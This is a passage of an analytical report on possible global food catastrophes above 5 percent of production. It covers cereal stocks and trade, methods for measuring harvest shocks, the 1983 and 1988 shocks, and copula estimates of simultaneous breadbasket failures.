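# Food catastrophes that disrupt more than five percent of global production: the candidate scenarios and how they are compared

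## Where the world's food comes from and why five percent matters

A global food catastrophe is a sudden loss of farm output so large that many countries run short of food at the same time. None has happened since worldwide harvest records began in 1961, but one could result from a summer of drought across several grain regions, a very large volcanic eruption, a nuclear war, or a long breakdown in the supply of electricity or fertilizer. Agronomists, climate scientists, economists and risk analysts have each studied some of these events, usually one at a time and in their own units, so it is hard to say which most deserves preparation. Comparing them has to start with the food system they would disrupt.

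### What the world grows and who eats it

According to Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) in *The largest crop production shocks*, crops supply more than 85 percent of human calories. Cereals, which are grasses grown for their seed, supply more of those calories than any other group of crops. On 4 December 2026, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) forecast that year's cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 percent below the 2025 record. That is about a kilogram, or 3,400 kilocalories, per person per day, one and a half times what an average person needs.

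*Cereals*, a chapter in the ten-year outlook by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and FAO, projects that by 2035 people will directly eat 40 percent of the world's cereals by weight and farm animals will eat 34 percent, both slightly more than today's shares. Biofuel and other industrial uses will take the remaining quarter. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that people directly eat 55 percent of the calories from all crops.

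The split differs a good deal from crop to crop. Subtracting the growth that the OECD expects by 2035 from its totals for that year gives a rough picture of each cereal as it stands now:

| Cereal | Output (million tonnes a year) | Exports (million tonnes a year) | Share exported | Main use | Chief exporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 1,260 | 184 | 15% | Feed (about half) | United States, Brazil, Argentina, Ukraine |
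| Wheat | 800 | 204 | 25% | Food (about two-thirds) | Russia, European Union, Canada, United States |
| Rice | 550 | 59 | 11% | Food | India, Viet Nam, Thailand, Pakistan, United States |
| Barley, sorghum, millet, oats, rye | 300 | 46 | 16% | Feed (just over half) | European Union, Russia, Canada, Australia, Argentina |

Maize and the grains in the last row, together called coarse grains, are the grains people eat least. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) forecast that the world would use 1,574 million tonnes of them in the 2025/26 season, of which people would eat 234 million and animals 927 million.

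China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil together produce most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, and the OECD expects the five largest producers of each cereal to grow between 51 and 72 percent of it in 2035. Exports are even more concentrated. Four countries supply about 90 percent of maize exports, and Russia alone supplies about a quarter of wheat exports.

Most grain never leaves the country that grew it. FAO's December forecast put world cereal trade in 2026/27 at 503.7 million tonnes, about 17 percent of the harvest. The share for all food is higher, around a quarter by the estimate that Jehn and colleagues use. These are averages, and the countries that matter most in a crisis are those that rely on imports. Much of Africa and parts of Asia import more cereals than they export, and the OECD expects most of these countries to remain net importers.

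### How much lies in store

Because grain can be stored, a bad harvest does not necessarily cause hunger that year. ПРАЙМ's *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of FAO's December figures, forecasts record cereal stocks of 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the current season. The world uses about 2,974 million tonnes a year, so the stocks-to-use ratio (stored grain divided by annual consumption) is roughly 33 percent, or four months' supply. The November edition of FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) gives the ratio as 32.4 percent.

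Other estimates of the reserve are quite different. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that stored food would last the world just under a year if all production stopped, and Africa and parts of Asia about six months. They also cite a 2010 estimate that wheat would run out in two to three months if production stopped at the time of year when stocks are low. Timing probably explains part of the gap. Stocks are largest just after harvest and shrink until the next one, and FAO counts what each country has left at the end of its season, when stocks are near their lowest. FAO's lower number is more useful for judging a harvest failure, because a failed harvest always comes when stocks are low, after people have been eating the old crop while the new one grew.

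Stored grain is also not always available to buy. China holds very large reserves for its own use, which typically inflate the figures for world wheat supplies, according to a market analyst writing for the news site Zawya. The main exporters keep much less. For coarse grains in 2025/26, FAO expected the exporters' stocks to equal 12.9 percent of what they use at home and ship abroad in a year, or less than seven weeks' worth, compared with 23.6 percent for the world as a whole. FAO attributed much of the increase behind the 2026 record to wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine because of disrupted exports. Cereals are also not interchangeable, and total stocks are rising even though the world will use about 6 million tonnes more rice than it harvests this season.

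### Why a small shortfall does so much harm

Five percent of the world's 3,000 million tonnes of cereal production is 150 million tonnes. Closing stocks are more than six times as large, and farm animals eat roughly a billion tonnes of cereals a year. The OECD puts loss and waste at 14 to 15 percent of cereal production, nearly three times the shortfall. If governments could share it out, nobody would need to starve.

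Markets ration scarce food by price, so the poorest buyers drop out first. Demand for staple foods hardly falls when prices rise, because a household that lives on rice will give up meat, new clothes and school fees before it gives up rice. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by one percent. If a fraction *s* of normal supply goes missing and neither stocks nor new planting replace it, the price has to rise by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(1/*ε*) before buyers want only what is left. With an illustrative *ε* of −0.1, a 5 percent shortfall raises the price by about 67 percent, and a 10 percent shortfall nearly triples it. With *ε* = −0.2, the rises are 29 and 69 percent. In practice, releasing stocks limits the price rise, and economists use more elaborate models to estimate how many people a lost harvest would leave hungry, but the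 formula shows why doubling a shortfall can much more than double the damage.

Trade concentrates the loss further. If the missing 150 million tonnes would have grown in exporting countries, and those countries keep feeding their own people and livestock as before, the full loss comes out of the 504 million tonnes traded internationally, and imports fall by about 30 percent. Governments can also reduce trade without any harvest failure by restricting exports. India restricted its rice exports in 2022 and 2023, and the OECD reports that rice prices stayed high through 2024 and fell during 2025, largely because India had lifted the restrictions.

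Livestock feed is the largest buffer against a food shortfall. Jehn and colleagues cite both world wars and the Great Chinese Famine as documented cases in which people ate what would have gone to animals, though they note that the switch can take time and infrastructure for some crops. Because people can eat feed crops, they count these crops as food in their figures for lost production. Feed is a less effective buffer across borders because a pig farmer in a rich country can outbid a poor family in another, and reversing that would probably take government orders.

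### Where the thresholds of 5 and 10 percent come from

The 5 percent threshold comes from experience, not from a physical limit. Jehn and colleagues found only one year since 1961 in which the world's crop calories fell more than 5 percent short of their trend. A loss of that size is therefore about the largest the modern food system has had to absorb, and a 10 percent loss would be larger than any it has faced. The nearest precedent is the Second World War, when food available per person worldwide fell by roughly 5 to 12 percent, though the sources are patchy.

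*It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes this range in its definition of a global catastrophic food failure, a food shortage that overwhelms the ability of governments and private firms to respond, so that only extraordinary measures will help. The paper gives four defining features of such a failure.

- **Rapid onset.** The loss comes faster than farmers can change crops or governments can build up reserves.
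- **Long duration.** It lasts for several years. A 10 percent loss takes about 300 million tonnes a year, which would use up all the cereal now in store in a little over three years, and the part of it that importers can actually buy much sooner.
- **Magnitude.** It affects 5 to 10 percent of the global food supply, or more.
- **Limited resilience.** It exceeds the normal means of coping.

The definition is useful, but only three of its criteria, onset, duration and magnitude, describe the event itself. Resilience describes the world that the event hits, and it changes with the level of stocks and the willingness of exporters to keep selling. The same drought could be a catastrophe after three poor seasons and cause only a year of bad prices after three good ones. Reserves and trade also explain how a loss of more than 5 percent could occur once since 1961 without causing a global catastrophic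 food failure. Five percent is therefore best read as the point where such a failure becomes a serious possibility. Magnitude and duration matter most for ranking events.

The range is also a minimum, and the events that exceed it vary widely in size. Wescombe and colleagues include both simultaneous weather disasters that cut yields (the harvest per hectare) by more than 10 percent and a nuclear winter or asteroid impact that could bring farming close to total collapse.

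### What falls outside

Slow decline is a different problem. If soil erosion or gradual warming cut potential output by half a percent each year, the loss would pass 5 percent in about ten years. But in that time plant breeders, farmers and importers could adjust, and the long-term trend would turn downwards, so no single year would fall far below what people expected. The distinction between slow and sudden is not always clear. Climate scientists call a change abrupt if it takes a few decades, which a grain trader would consider slow, and pollinators might disappear quickly or over a lifetime.

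Hunger caused by poverty or war is separate too, and at present far more common. South Sudan's worst harvest loss on record, in 2017, was 8.3 percent, which is mild by African standards. Jehn and colleagues recount that famine nonetheless followed because food aid was withheld as a weapon of war, with 100,000 people facing starvation and more than 40 percent of the country in urgent need of food aid. A milder case arose in late 2026, when FAO's index of food prices was 5.4 percent higher in November than a year before, despite record grain stocks. Maximo Torero, FAO's chief economist, said in Xinhua's *FAO chief economist calls for global cooperation on food security* (2026) that rising prices were a bigger danger than any shortage of food. He said prices carried a "risk premium" because buyers feared future shortages, and he expected import-dependent African countries to be among the first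 to suffer.

Excluding these problems does not make them less serious. They need different remedies, chiefly income support, aid and peace, whereas a physical shortage requires more food or a different use of existing food. The two kinds of problem overlap, because a production loss mostly kills people who are too poor to buy food.

### The candidates and how to compare them

Most of the candidate scenarios appear in the paper by Wescombe and colleagues. The biological ones come from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit to which several of those researchers belong.

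- **Extreme weather in several farming regions at once.** Drought, heat or flood ruins harvests in several breadbaskets, the regions that grow a large share of the world's grain, in the same year.
- **Abrupt climate change.** The main worry is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry heat north in the Atlantic. Wescombe and colleagues warn that it could remove half of the area suited to wheat and maize.
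- **Crop pests, diseases and weeds.** A new or newly resistant organism spreads through a staple crop.
- **The loss of pollinators.** Bees and other insects die off faster than growers can replace their work.
- **Asteroid impacts.** Dust and soot in the upper atmosphere dim the sun and cool the ground.
- **Volcanic eruptions.** Sulphate particles do the same, usually for a few years.
- **Nuclear war.** Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, possibly for a decade.
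- **Failures of electricity, fertilizer supply and trade.** The weather stays normal, but farmers lose the inputs that modern yields depend on, or the ships stop. Wescombe and colleagues put the possible loss of production at up to 40 percent across staple crops.

The list is surely incomplete. ALLFED observes that researchers recognised many of the known threats only in the last few decades.

Such different events can be compared if each has the same four-part entry. The first part is the **chance per year** that the event cuts world production by more than 5 percent. This can be considerably lower than the chance of the event itself, since a nuclear war might burn too few cities to cool the climate. Forecasts are often stated as a chance per century and need converting to a yearly figure. Wescombe and colleagues report forecasts that put nuclear war, the collapse of the AMOC and an eruption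 big enough to alter the climate at more than 10 percent each over the century. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over a hundred years is about 0.1 percent a year, or one event in roughly 950 years. Spreading the chance evenly is reasonable for volcanoes but doubtful for the AMOC, where the danger grows as the planet warms.

The second part is the **share of production lost in the worst year**, measured in crop calories against the trend. The third is the **duration**, because a 10 percent loss that lasts five years does far more harm than one that lasts a single season. The last is the **strength of the evidence**, which is strong where harvest records contain comparable events, moderate where the estimate rests on computer models that researchers have checked against real events, and weak where it rests on expert judgement or a single untested model.

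## Choosing a measure of lost food production

World maize output dropped by 20 percent in 1983, according to The Conversation's *Synchronizing food production can have disastrous effects*, but total crop calories fell less than 5 percent below their trend that year. Comparing the maize figure with a calorie loss from another disaster would therefore be misleading. The apparent size of a loss depends on the unit, the baseline, the period, and whether it is measured before or after farmers and markets have adjusted.

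### Tonnes, calories and single crops

FAO publishes harvests in tonnes, which works well enough for cereals because they are all dry and similar in energy. Tonnes are a poor measure of food in general, since a tonne of tomatoes is mostly water and holds about a twentieth of the calories in a tonne of wheat. Jehn and colleagues therefore multiply each crop's tonnage by its energy content and add up the results for the main cereals, sugar crops, oil crops, roots, fruits and vegetables. They chose calories because no country can prevent famine without enough of them. However, the total leaves out meat, milk and fish, and it barely changes when fruit or vegetable harvests fail, though people would then go short of vitamins.

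Losses in a single crop nearly always look worse than the loss in total production. Besides the maize loss of 1983, The Conversation lists a 14 percent dip in soya beans in 1976 and an 8 percent dip in rice in 2002, but total calories did not fall 5 percent below trend in any of those years. The rice figure is still the better warning for a country that depends on rice, but comparing a wheat disease with a volcanic eruption requires the total.

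Some of the crops in that total would be hard for people to eat, mainly seed cotton, rapeseed and soya beans. When Jehn and colleagues left these three out, most countries' worst loss changed by a percentage point or less.

### Last year or the trend

The previous harvest is the simplest baseline but a poor one, because it may have been unusually large. FAO forecasts that cereal production in 2026 will be 1.7 percent below 2025, but 2025 was a record, so the drop may be no more than a return to normal. The maize figures for 1983 have the same problem. The USDA Economic Research Service, the US agriculture department's research arm, describes the American harvests of 1981 and 1982 as bumper crops, so any fall measured from them looks steeper than it was.

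Jehn and colleagues instead fit a trend with a Savitzky-Golay filter, a standard way of smoothing a jagged series. For each year the filter takes a window of 15 years (the year itself and seven on either side) and finds the cubic curve that passes closest to those 15 points. The height of the curve in the middle year is the expected output, and the shock is

shock = (actual output − expected output) / expected output.

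The window then moves on by a year and the filter fits a new curve. The team added a rule that a year counts as a shock only if output also fell from the year before. Without it, a year of rising output could count as a shock because a big jump soon afterwards had pulled the curve up. For the United States, windows of 7 and 21 years changed the sizes of the shocks but gave the same three worst years in the same order. Smoothing with a Gaussian filter instead gave very similar results. *Climate variability and simultaneous breadbasket yield shocks* (Anderson, Baethgen and colleagues, 2023) used that filter on maize and wheat yields going back to 1900.

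The method understates losses because the bad year is one of the 15 points used to fit the trend and pulls the curve down. In a cubic fit over 15 years, the middle year carries about 15 percent of the weight, so an isolated loss comes out roughly a seventh too small. A measured shock of 5.5 percent would be about 6.4 percent against a trend fitted without the bad year.

This method measures long losses much less accurately. If output fell 10 percent below trend and stayed there for five years, the fitted curve would fall too. The filter would show a shock of only about 4 percent in the first year, and the rule about the previous year would exclude the other four because output had stopped falling. This hardly matters for a record made up of droughts, but a centred filter is unsuitable for estimating losses from a nuclear winter. Simulations of such events avoid the problem by comparing the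 disaster with a run of the same model without it.

Disaster reports provide a different baseline. FAO's *Part 2 Impact of Extreme Events on Agriculture and their Measurement* estimates losses by combining production data for 191 commodities in 205 countries and territories with a database of recorded disasters. Its estimates include livestock and can capture local damage that a national trend averages out. But they do not count good harvests elsewhere, so they cannot show whether the world as a whole ran short, and they miss losses that nobody reported as a disaster.

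### The worst year or the sum of years

A drought is usually over in a season, and its worst year describes it well. For longer events, the worst year understates the harm, so severity also includes duration. Adding up the losses over all the years would not be enough, because a 10 percent annual loss for five years and a 5 percent annual loss for ten both total half a year's output, but farmers would have far longer to adapt to the second.

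Annual records also divide time at an arbitrary point. Drought damaged maize crops in southern Africa early in 1983 and in the United States that summer. If the American losses had come first and the African losses had followed in the next calendar year, the annual figures would have shown two smaller shocks instead of one.

### Before or after farmers and markets respond

Harvest records include the effects of farmers' responses to a disaster. Some farmers replanted or irrigated more, and others, in places with better weather, sowed more land once prices rose. Simulations often leave out these responses and assume the same fields grow the same crops. For the same weather, simulated losses therefore tend to be larger than recorded ones, so a simulated loss of 10 percent is not directly comparable to a recorded one.

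Economic models estimate the effects that remain after trade and prices adjust. Food Security Portal's *Will extreme weather lead to multiple breadbasket failures* (2025) describes a simulation in which a 25 percent fall in yields of all crops in North America and Europe raises world food prices by 10 to 14 percent. Because the price rise also depends on the model's assumptions about trade and stocks, it is a poor guide to the size of the original event. The loss before any response is a better measure for ranking events, and the hunger that follows is a separate calculation.

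### The shocks of 1988 and 1983

The largest global shock in the record that Jehn and colleagues compiled, which runs from 1961 to 2023, came in 1988 and measured just over 5.5 percent. Its main cause was a severe and widespread drought in the United States, a country that grew around 20 percent of the world's crop calories and that year lost 29 percent of its output. Multiplying the two gives

0.20 × 29% = 5.8%,

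which is the whole of the global shortfall, within rounding. The rest of the world, taken together, had an ordinary year. So the worst shock in six decades needed only one country to fail. If a second region growing 10 percent of the world's calories had lost the same share that summer, the global loss would have been almost 9 percent.

American output fell even further below trend in 1983, which Jehn and colleagues list as the worst year for the United States. Yet the world total stayed within 5 percent of its trend, so harvests elsewhere were probably better than usual. For maize, though, 1983 was the worse year. *Synchronous crop failures and climate-forced production variability* (Anderson, Seager and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the most pronounced case in the modern record of one crop failing in several regions at once. The paper attributes the failure to a very strong El Niño,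 a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. According to Food Security Portal, maize yields fell by close to 30 percent in the United States and by 11 percent worldwide.

World maize production fell by 20 percent, nearly twice as much as yields, because farmers also harvested less land. Because its grain stores were overflowing, the US government had offered farmers surplus grain if they left fields unplanted, under a programme called payment-in-kind. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, US maize output was supposed to drop by a third but dropped by half once the drought arrived. This is consistent with a 30 percent fall in yields, which would reduce two-thirds of the usual crop to 47 percent.

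On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall in American maize was deliberate. An audit for the US Congress also found that the programme had a larger effect than the drought. According to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, stocks of the crops in the programme shrank by 62.4 percent, and the auditors attributed 35.5 points of that to the programme and 26.9 to the drought. Jehn and colleagues attribute the 1983 shock to drought, which is fair for yields but doubtful for production. This is a reason to check the causes behind any single figure before using it as a precedent for bad weather.

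American maize prices rose by only 26 percent even though the harvest was cut in half, because the surplus that had prompted the programme made up for part of the loss. Stocks ended at their lowest level since 1975/76. The drought spared American wheat, and maize supplies only part of the world's calories, so an 11 percent fall in world maize yields caused a much smaller percentage loss of food.

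### Why continents fail often and the world rarely

Losses of 5 percent or more are common at smaller scales. Jehn and colleagues counted 2,800 among individual countries, or about 44 a year. They also counted 51 among continents, with at least one continent affected every 1.8 years on average. That implies about 35 affected years, so in a fair number of them two or more continents had such losses without a comparable fall in world production.

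In most countries, the worst year on record brought a far larger percentage loss of food production than the world's worst year did. The average national loss in the worst year was 29 percent. Zimbabwe lost 70 percent in 1992 and Botswana lost 80 percent in its worst year, while countries in much of Asia and central Europe lost between 5 and 15 percent in theirs.

Good harvests in one place usually offset bad ones in another. Jehn and colleagues compared each country's good and bad years with those of the rest of the world. Harvests in Europe, North America, China and India tend to rise and fall with the rest, while those in most of Africa, parts of the Middle East, Central Asia and northern South America tend to move in the opposite direction. The comparison ignores how much each country grows, and many of the countries that move against the rest grow little grain for export, so they can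 offset only a limited part of a shortfall elsewhere. Brazil, which does grow a great deal, moved against the rest of the world over the whole period but with it in the data from 2003 onwards, so one of the larger offsets may have disappeared.

To identify the cause of each country's worst year, the team had an AI model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search for documents about a crisis in that place and time, and then read the documents themselves. Climate, mostly drought, was the most common cause and also the most damaging, with an average loss of 32 percent. Losses averaged 30 percent for mismanagement, 29 for storms and other natural hazards, 27 for conflict, and 21 each for economic crises and policy changes. Climate's share of these worst years grew from about a quarter in the 1960s to between 50 and 60 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. The causes are less certain than the losses, because a search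 for a crisis in a country that had a bad harvest will usually find one, and the team accepts that some of the matches may be false.

### What one event in 63 years can prove

An exceedance curve plots how often losses of each size or worse occurred. The global curve falls steeply. Shortfalls of under 1 percent occurred in about 48 percent of years, losses above 3 percent in about 10 percent, and a loss above 5 percent once in 63 years. The return period is one divided by the yearly frequency, so it is about 10 years for a loss above 3 percent and 63 years for a loss above 5 percent.

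A 1-in-63-year loss does not occur on a fixed schedule. If the chance really is 1 in 63 every year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 38 percent over the next 30 years and about 63 percent over 63 years.

The larger problem is that a single event says very little about the true rate. Suppose that losses above 5 percent strike independently at a steady average rate, so that their number in any stretch of years follows the Poisson distribution. If 63 years bring *μ* such losses on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*μ*), and the chance of seeing one at most is e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ*). A 95 percent interval keeps every value of *μ* that does not make the single observed event too surprising:

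- At the low end, even one event had only a 2.5 percent chance of happening. Solving 1 − e^(−*μ*) = 0.025 gives *μ* = 0.025.
- At the high end, one event or fewer had only a 2.5 percent chance. Solving e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ*) = 0.025 gives *μ* = 5.57.

Dividing 63 years by each value gives return periods of about 2,500 years and 11 years. Repeating this for other sizes of loss shows how quickly the evidence runs out.

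| Loss against trend | Times seen, 1961–2023 | Simple return period | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3% | About 6 | 10 years | 5 to 29 years |
| Above 5% | 1 | 63 years | 11 to 2,500 years |
| Above 10% | 0 | Unknown | 17 years or longer |

We can therefore learn almost nothing about a 10 percent loss from the harvest record alone, except that it does not happen every decade. Extending the curve beyond its last point would not help much either, because that works only if the largest losses have the same causes as the small ones, and a very large loss could come from an asteroid impact rather than a dry summer.

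The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2024) found in *Observed trends in multiple breadbasket yield shocks* that yield shocks in the main grain regions have become less frequent over six decades, even as extreme weather there has become more common. Records back to 1900 also show fewer simultaneous failures of maize or wheat between 1975 and 2017 than between 1931 and 1975. If the trend had continued, 1 in 63 would be too high for today. Under most forecasts, however, warming will reverse the trend, at least for maize.

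### The world wars

The years most likely to contain a second or third event lie outside the FAO series. Estimates of the fall in food per person during the Second World War range from 5 percent, published by FAO in 1955, to 12 percent, from a later historian. Jehn and colleagues also cite output losses of 20 to 40 percent in many European countries during that war. For the First World War, they have only scattered national figures. Many European countries lost 40 percent or more of their food production and cut rations by about as much, so Jehn and colleagues infer that the global loss was similar to that of the Second World War.

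These figures compare the start of the war with its end, whereas the 5.5 percent for 1988 compares one year with its trend. Food per person also falls whenever the population grows and output stands still. On the modern measure, the wartime losses could therefore be somewhat smaller than they look. Longer yield records cannot settle the matter, because the series that starts in 1900 omits the war years in the regions most affected, so that fighting would not distort a study of climate.

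Taking the evidence at face value and counting each war as one event gives three events between 1900 and 2023. The Poisson interval then narrows to between once in 14 years and once in 200 years. This assumes that no other year before 1961 qualified, which nobody can check. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 was almost over when the FAO series began, and harvest records for the cold summer after the 1815 Tambora eruption are too sparse to support a firm conclusion.

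### Estimating losses that nobody has recorded

No harvest records exist for most of the candidate disasters, and researchers have three ways to estimate the losses.

One way to estimate lost production is **historical analogy**, which scales up a past event or moves it to a new setting. Its main advantage is that the figure reflects how real farmers, governments and plants responded, including in ways a model would miss. A more ambitious version combines crop failures that happened at different times. *Synchronized failure of global crop production* (2019) estimates that if every growing area failed at once, the world would lose between 17 and 34 percent of its rice, wheat, soya and maize. That is a rough upper limit for losses from bad weather, but not from events that would damage crops in ways absent from the historical record. Analogies also become less reliable as farming changes. European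 farmers in 1943 ploughed with horses and used little synthetic fertilizer, so their losses are a weak guide to what a modern farm would lose if its supplies stopped.

Another is the **crop model**, a computer simulation of plant growth. The most detailed kind works through the season a day at a time. In simplified form, each day's growth is

growth = sunlight × share the leaves catch × conversion efficiency × stress factor,

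where the stress factor runs from 1, for a plant with all it needs, down to 0, and falls when water or nutrients run short or the temperature is wrong. Temperature also sets how quickly the plant moves from making leaves to filling grain. At harvest the model turns part of the accumulated growth into yield. Researchers run it once with normal weather and once with the weather of the disaster, and the difference is the estimated loss. If sunlight dropped by a fifth and nothing else changed, the formula would cut growth by about a fifth, but a sky dark enough to do that would also cool the ground, and cold can stop a crop from ripening or kill it outright.

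A simpler kind of model leaves out the biology and fits a statistical relation between past yields and past weather. For example, the 2023 study by Anderson and colleagues relates yields to soil moisture and temperature extremes, adding up the heat above 29 °C for maize and 26 °C for wheat. Such models do well within the range of weather they were fitted to. A summer far colder than any farmer has seen lies outside that range, so estimates for sunlight reduction rely on the daily simulations. Those are also based on field data from ordinary years, so the safest practice is to run several and see how much their results differ.

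The last method is **multiplying a crop's share by its loss**, as in the calculation for 1988, but with crops in place of countries. Wheat supplies around 20 percent of the calories people eat, according to *Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields*. A disease that destroyed half the world's wheat would remove about 10 percent of those calories. This is often the only option for pests, and the arithmetic is easy to check. The weak point is usually the share, because a crop's share of what people eat can differ a good deal from its share of what farmers grow, especially for maize, most of which goes to animals and industry. An estimate that mixes the two can be badly wrong even if its figure for the loss is right.

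## Extreme weather in several farming regions at once

Drought ruins crops somewhere every year, so the record of harvests lost to bad weather is longer than the record for any other candidate disaster. World output falls short by more than 5 percent only when a very large producer has a disastrous season, as the United States did in 1988, or when several major farming regions have poor seasons at once, which researchers call a multiple breadbasket failure.

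Studies disagree on how poor a harvest must be to count as a failure. *The Risks of Multiple Breadbasket Failures in the 21st Century* (2017), from Boston University's Pardee Center, requires only a major fall in a year's yield. Some studies count any harvest among the worst quarter of years, and others require a yield at least 10 percent below expectation. In the regions that Anderson and colleagues examined in 2023, the worst quarter starts at a shortfall of 5 to 10 percent, so the 10 percent rule counts fewer events.

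### Why harvests fail together

Oceans and high-altitude winds connect the weather of distant regions. In an ordinary year, trade winds push warm surface water towards the western Pacific, where it feeds heavy rain over Indonesia and northern Australia. During El Niño the winds weaken, the warm water spreads east and the rain moves with it. Indonesia, eastern Australia, India and southern Africa tend to turn dry, while south-eastern South America tends to get more rain than usual. A single El Niño can therefore damage harvests in Asia, Australia and Africa while improving them in South America.

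Two other cycles work in a similar way. The Indian Ocean Dipole is a swing in the sea temperature difference between the western and eastern Indian Ocean. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a swing in air pressure that steers winter storms towards northern or southern Europe. Anderson and colleagues found that each of these cycles, like El Niño, changed the chance of two given breadbaskets failing in the same year by up to 20 to 40 percent. The North Atlantic Oscillation had the strongest effect on the number of wheat failures worldwide, even though it affects only northern breadbaskets and gets less attention than El Niño.

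The jet stream, a band of fast wind about ten kilometres up, can also bring bad weather to several regions at once. It bends into waves, which sometimes stop moving. Places under the northward bulges stay hot and dry for weeks, while those under the southward dips stay cool and wet. Kornhuber, Coumou and colleagues (2020), in *Amplified Rossby waves enhance risk of concurrent heatwaves in major breadbasket regions*, identified two patterns, one with five waves around the hemisphere and one with seven, that tend to settle in the same positions each time. The five-wave pattern brings heat to central North America, eastern Europe and eastern Asia at the same time. In summers with two or more weeks of either pattern, crop production in the affected regions was 4 percent lower on average, and up to 11 percent lower in the worst-hit region.

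The damage a hot spell does to a crop depends on when it comes. A maize field sheds its pollen within a week or two, and drought delays the silks that catch it, so a tall, green plant can still set few kernels. Extreme heat can also kill the pollen. The US maize crop failed in 1983 even though rainfall and soil moisture in the Corn Belt were close to average over the whole growing season, according to Challinor, Elliott and colleagues in *Climate and global crop production shocks*, the crop annex to a 2015 report by a joint UK–US taskforce. The damage came from heat and dryness in July and especially August, when maize flowers and fills its grain. The maize belts of the United States, Europe and northern China lie at similar latitudes and flower within weeks of each other, so one spell of stalled weather could hit all of them when they are most vulnerable.

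Drought also does more damage in the regions that export grain. Live Science's *Crop Failure and Fading Food Supplies* describes work by Lesk and colleagues, who compared 2,800 weather disasters between 1964 and 2007 with the harvests of 16 cereals in 177 countries. Droughts cut cereal production in North America, Europe and Australasia by an average of 19.9 percent, roughly double the global average.

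### How to calculate the joint risk

The chance that several regions have bad harvests in the same year depends on the chance in each region and on how strongly their harvests are correlated. If three regions each have a bad harvest one year in ten, and their harvests are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in a thousand years on average.

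Now suppose that one year in five is an El Niño year, when each region's chance of failure is 30 percent, and that in other years it is 5 percent. Each region still fails one year in ten, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. But the chance that all three fail together is now

0.2 × 0.30³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.0055,

which is five and a half times as high. El Niño can also spread failures out. If it usually helps the third region, whose chance of failure is 2 percent in El Niño years and 12 percent in others, a triple failure becomes rarer than it would be by pure chance. The table shows how many years out of 10,000 would have each number of failures.

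| Regions failing in the same year | Independent | El Niño harms all three | El Niño harms two and helps one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 7,545 | 7,314 |
| One | 2,430 | 1,965 | 2,378 |
| Two | 270 | 435 | 302 |
| Three | 10 | 55 | 6 |

Each column contains 3,000 regional failures. In the middle column they are concentrated in fewer years, so years with few failures and years with many both become more common.

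Real climate links are more complicated than an El Niño that is either present or absent, so researchers describe them with a copula, a function that specifies how several variables move together. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Fit each region's yields.** Remove the trend and fit a curve *F* to what remains, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance of a yield of *x* or lower.
2. **Convert yields to ranks.** Replace each yield with its value of *F*, which runs from 0 for the worst harvests to 1 for the best. All regions are now on the same scale.
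3. **Fit the copula.** Choose a function *C*(*u*, *v*) that gives the chance that one region's rank is at or below *u* while the other's is at or below *v*. For independent regions, *C*(*u*, *v*) = *uv*.
4. **Simulate many years.** Draw perhaps 100,000 sets of ranks from the copula, convert them back to yields, multiply by the area harvested and add up the regions.
5. **Count the bad years.** The share of simulated years with a loss above the threshold is the annual probability.

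The weak point is the third step. Two copulas can have the same overall correlation and still differ a great deal about disasters. The Gaussian copula comes from the bell curve. The Clayton copula, which in its simplest form is *C*(*u*, *v*) = 1/(1/*u* + 1/*v* − 1), ties bad years together more tightly than good ones. Set both to the same moderate rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of one-third) and compare how often two regions have very bad harvests in the same year:

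| Both regions have a harvest as bad as | Independent | Gaussian | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their worst year in 10 | 1% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Their worst year in 100 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.50% |

Harvest failures in two regions at once are 1.6 times as likely under the Clayton copula as under the Gaussian copula at the one-in-ten level, and about four times as likely at the one-in-a-hundred level. Fifty years of harvests include almost no double failures at the one-in-a-hundred level, so it is hard to tell from the data which copula is right.

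### Copula estimates for the main crops

Gaupp, Hall and colleagues (2019) made the best-known estimates of this kind in *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure*. They applied the copula to weather and used yields only to decide what counts as bad weather. For each crop and breadbasket, they picked one to three weather measures that earlier research had tied to yields, such as the number of days above 29 °C for American maize, or the highest temperatures in January and February, when Argentine soya flowers. They then used a linear regression for each state or province to find the weather that corresponds to a 25th-percentile yield, and counted any year with worse weather as a climate risk.

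One simple formula can't describe how seven regions vary together, so the team used a vine copula, which builds the joint distribution from pairs. It starts with the pairs that move together most closely, then adds others to capture the dependence the earlier ones leave unexplained. For each pair, the team chose the copula type that best fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. They then compared 1967–1990 with 1991–2012.

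| Crop | Breadbaskets | Share of world crop covered | Chance per year that all are at risk, 1967–1990 | The same, 1991–2012 | Minimum loss if all fail (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 7 | 56% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 18.8 |
| Maize | 6 | 56% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 25.9 |
| Soya beans | 5 | 73% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 12.6 |
| Rice | 3 | 38% | 21.2% | 11.8% | 0.5 |

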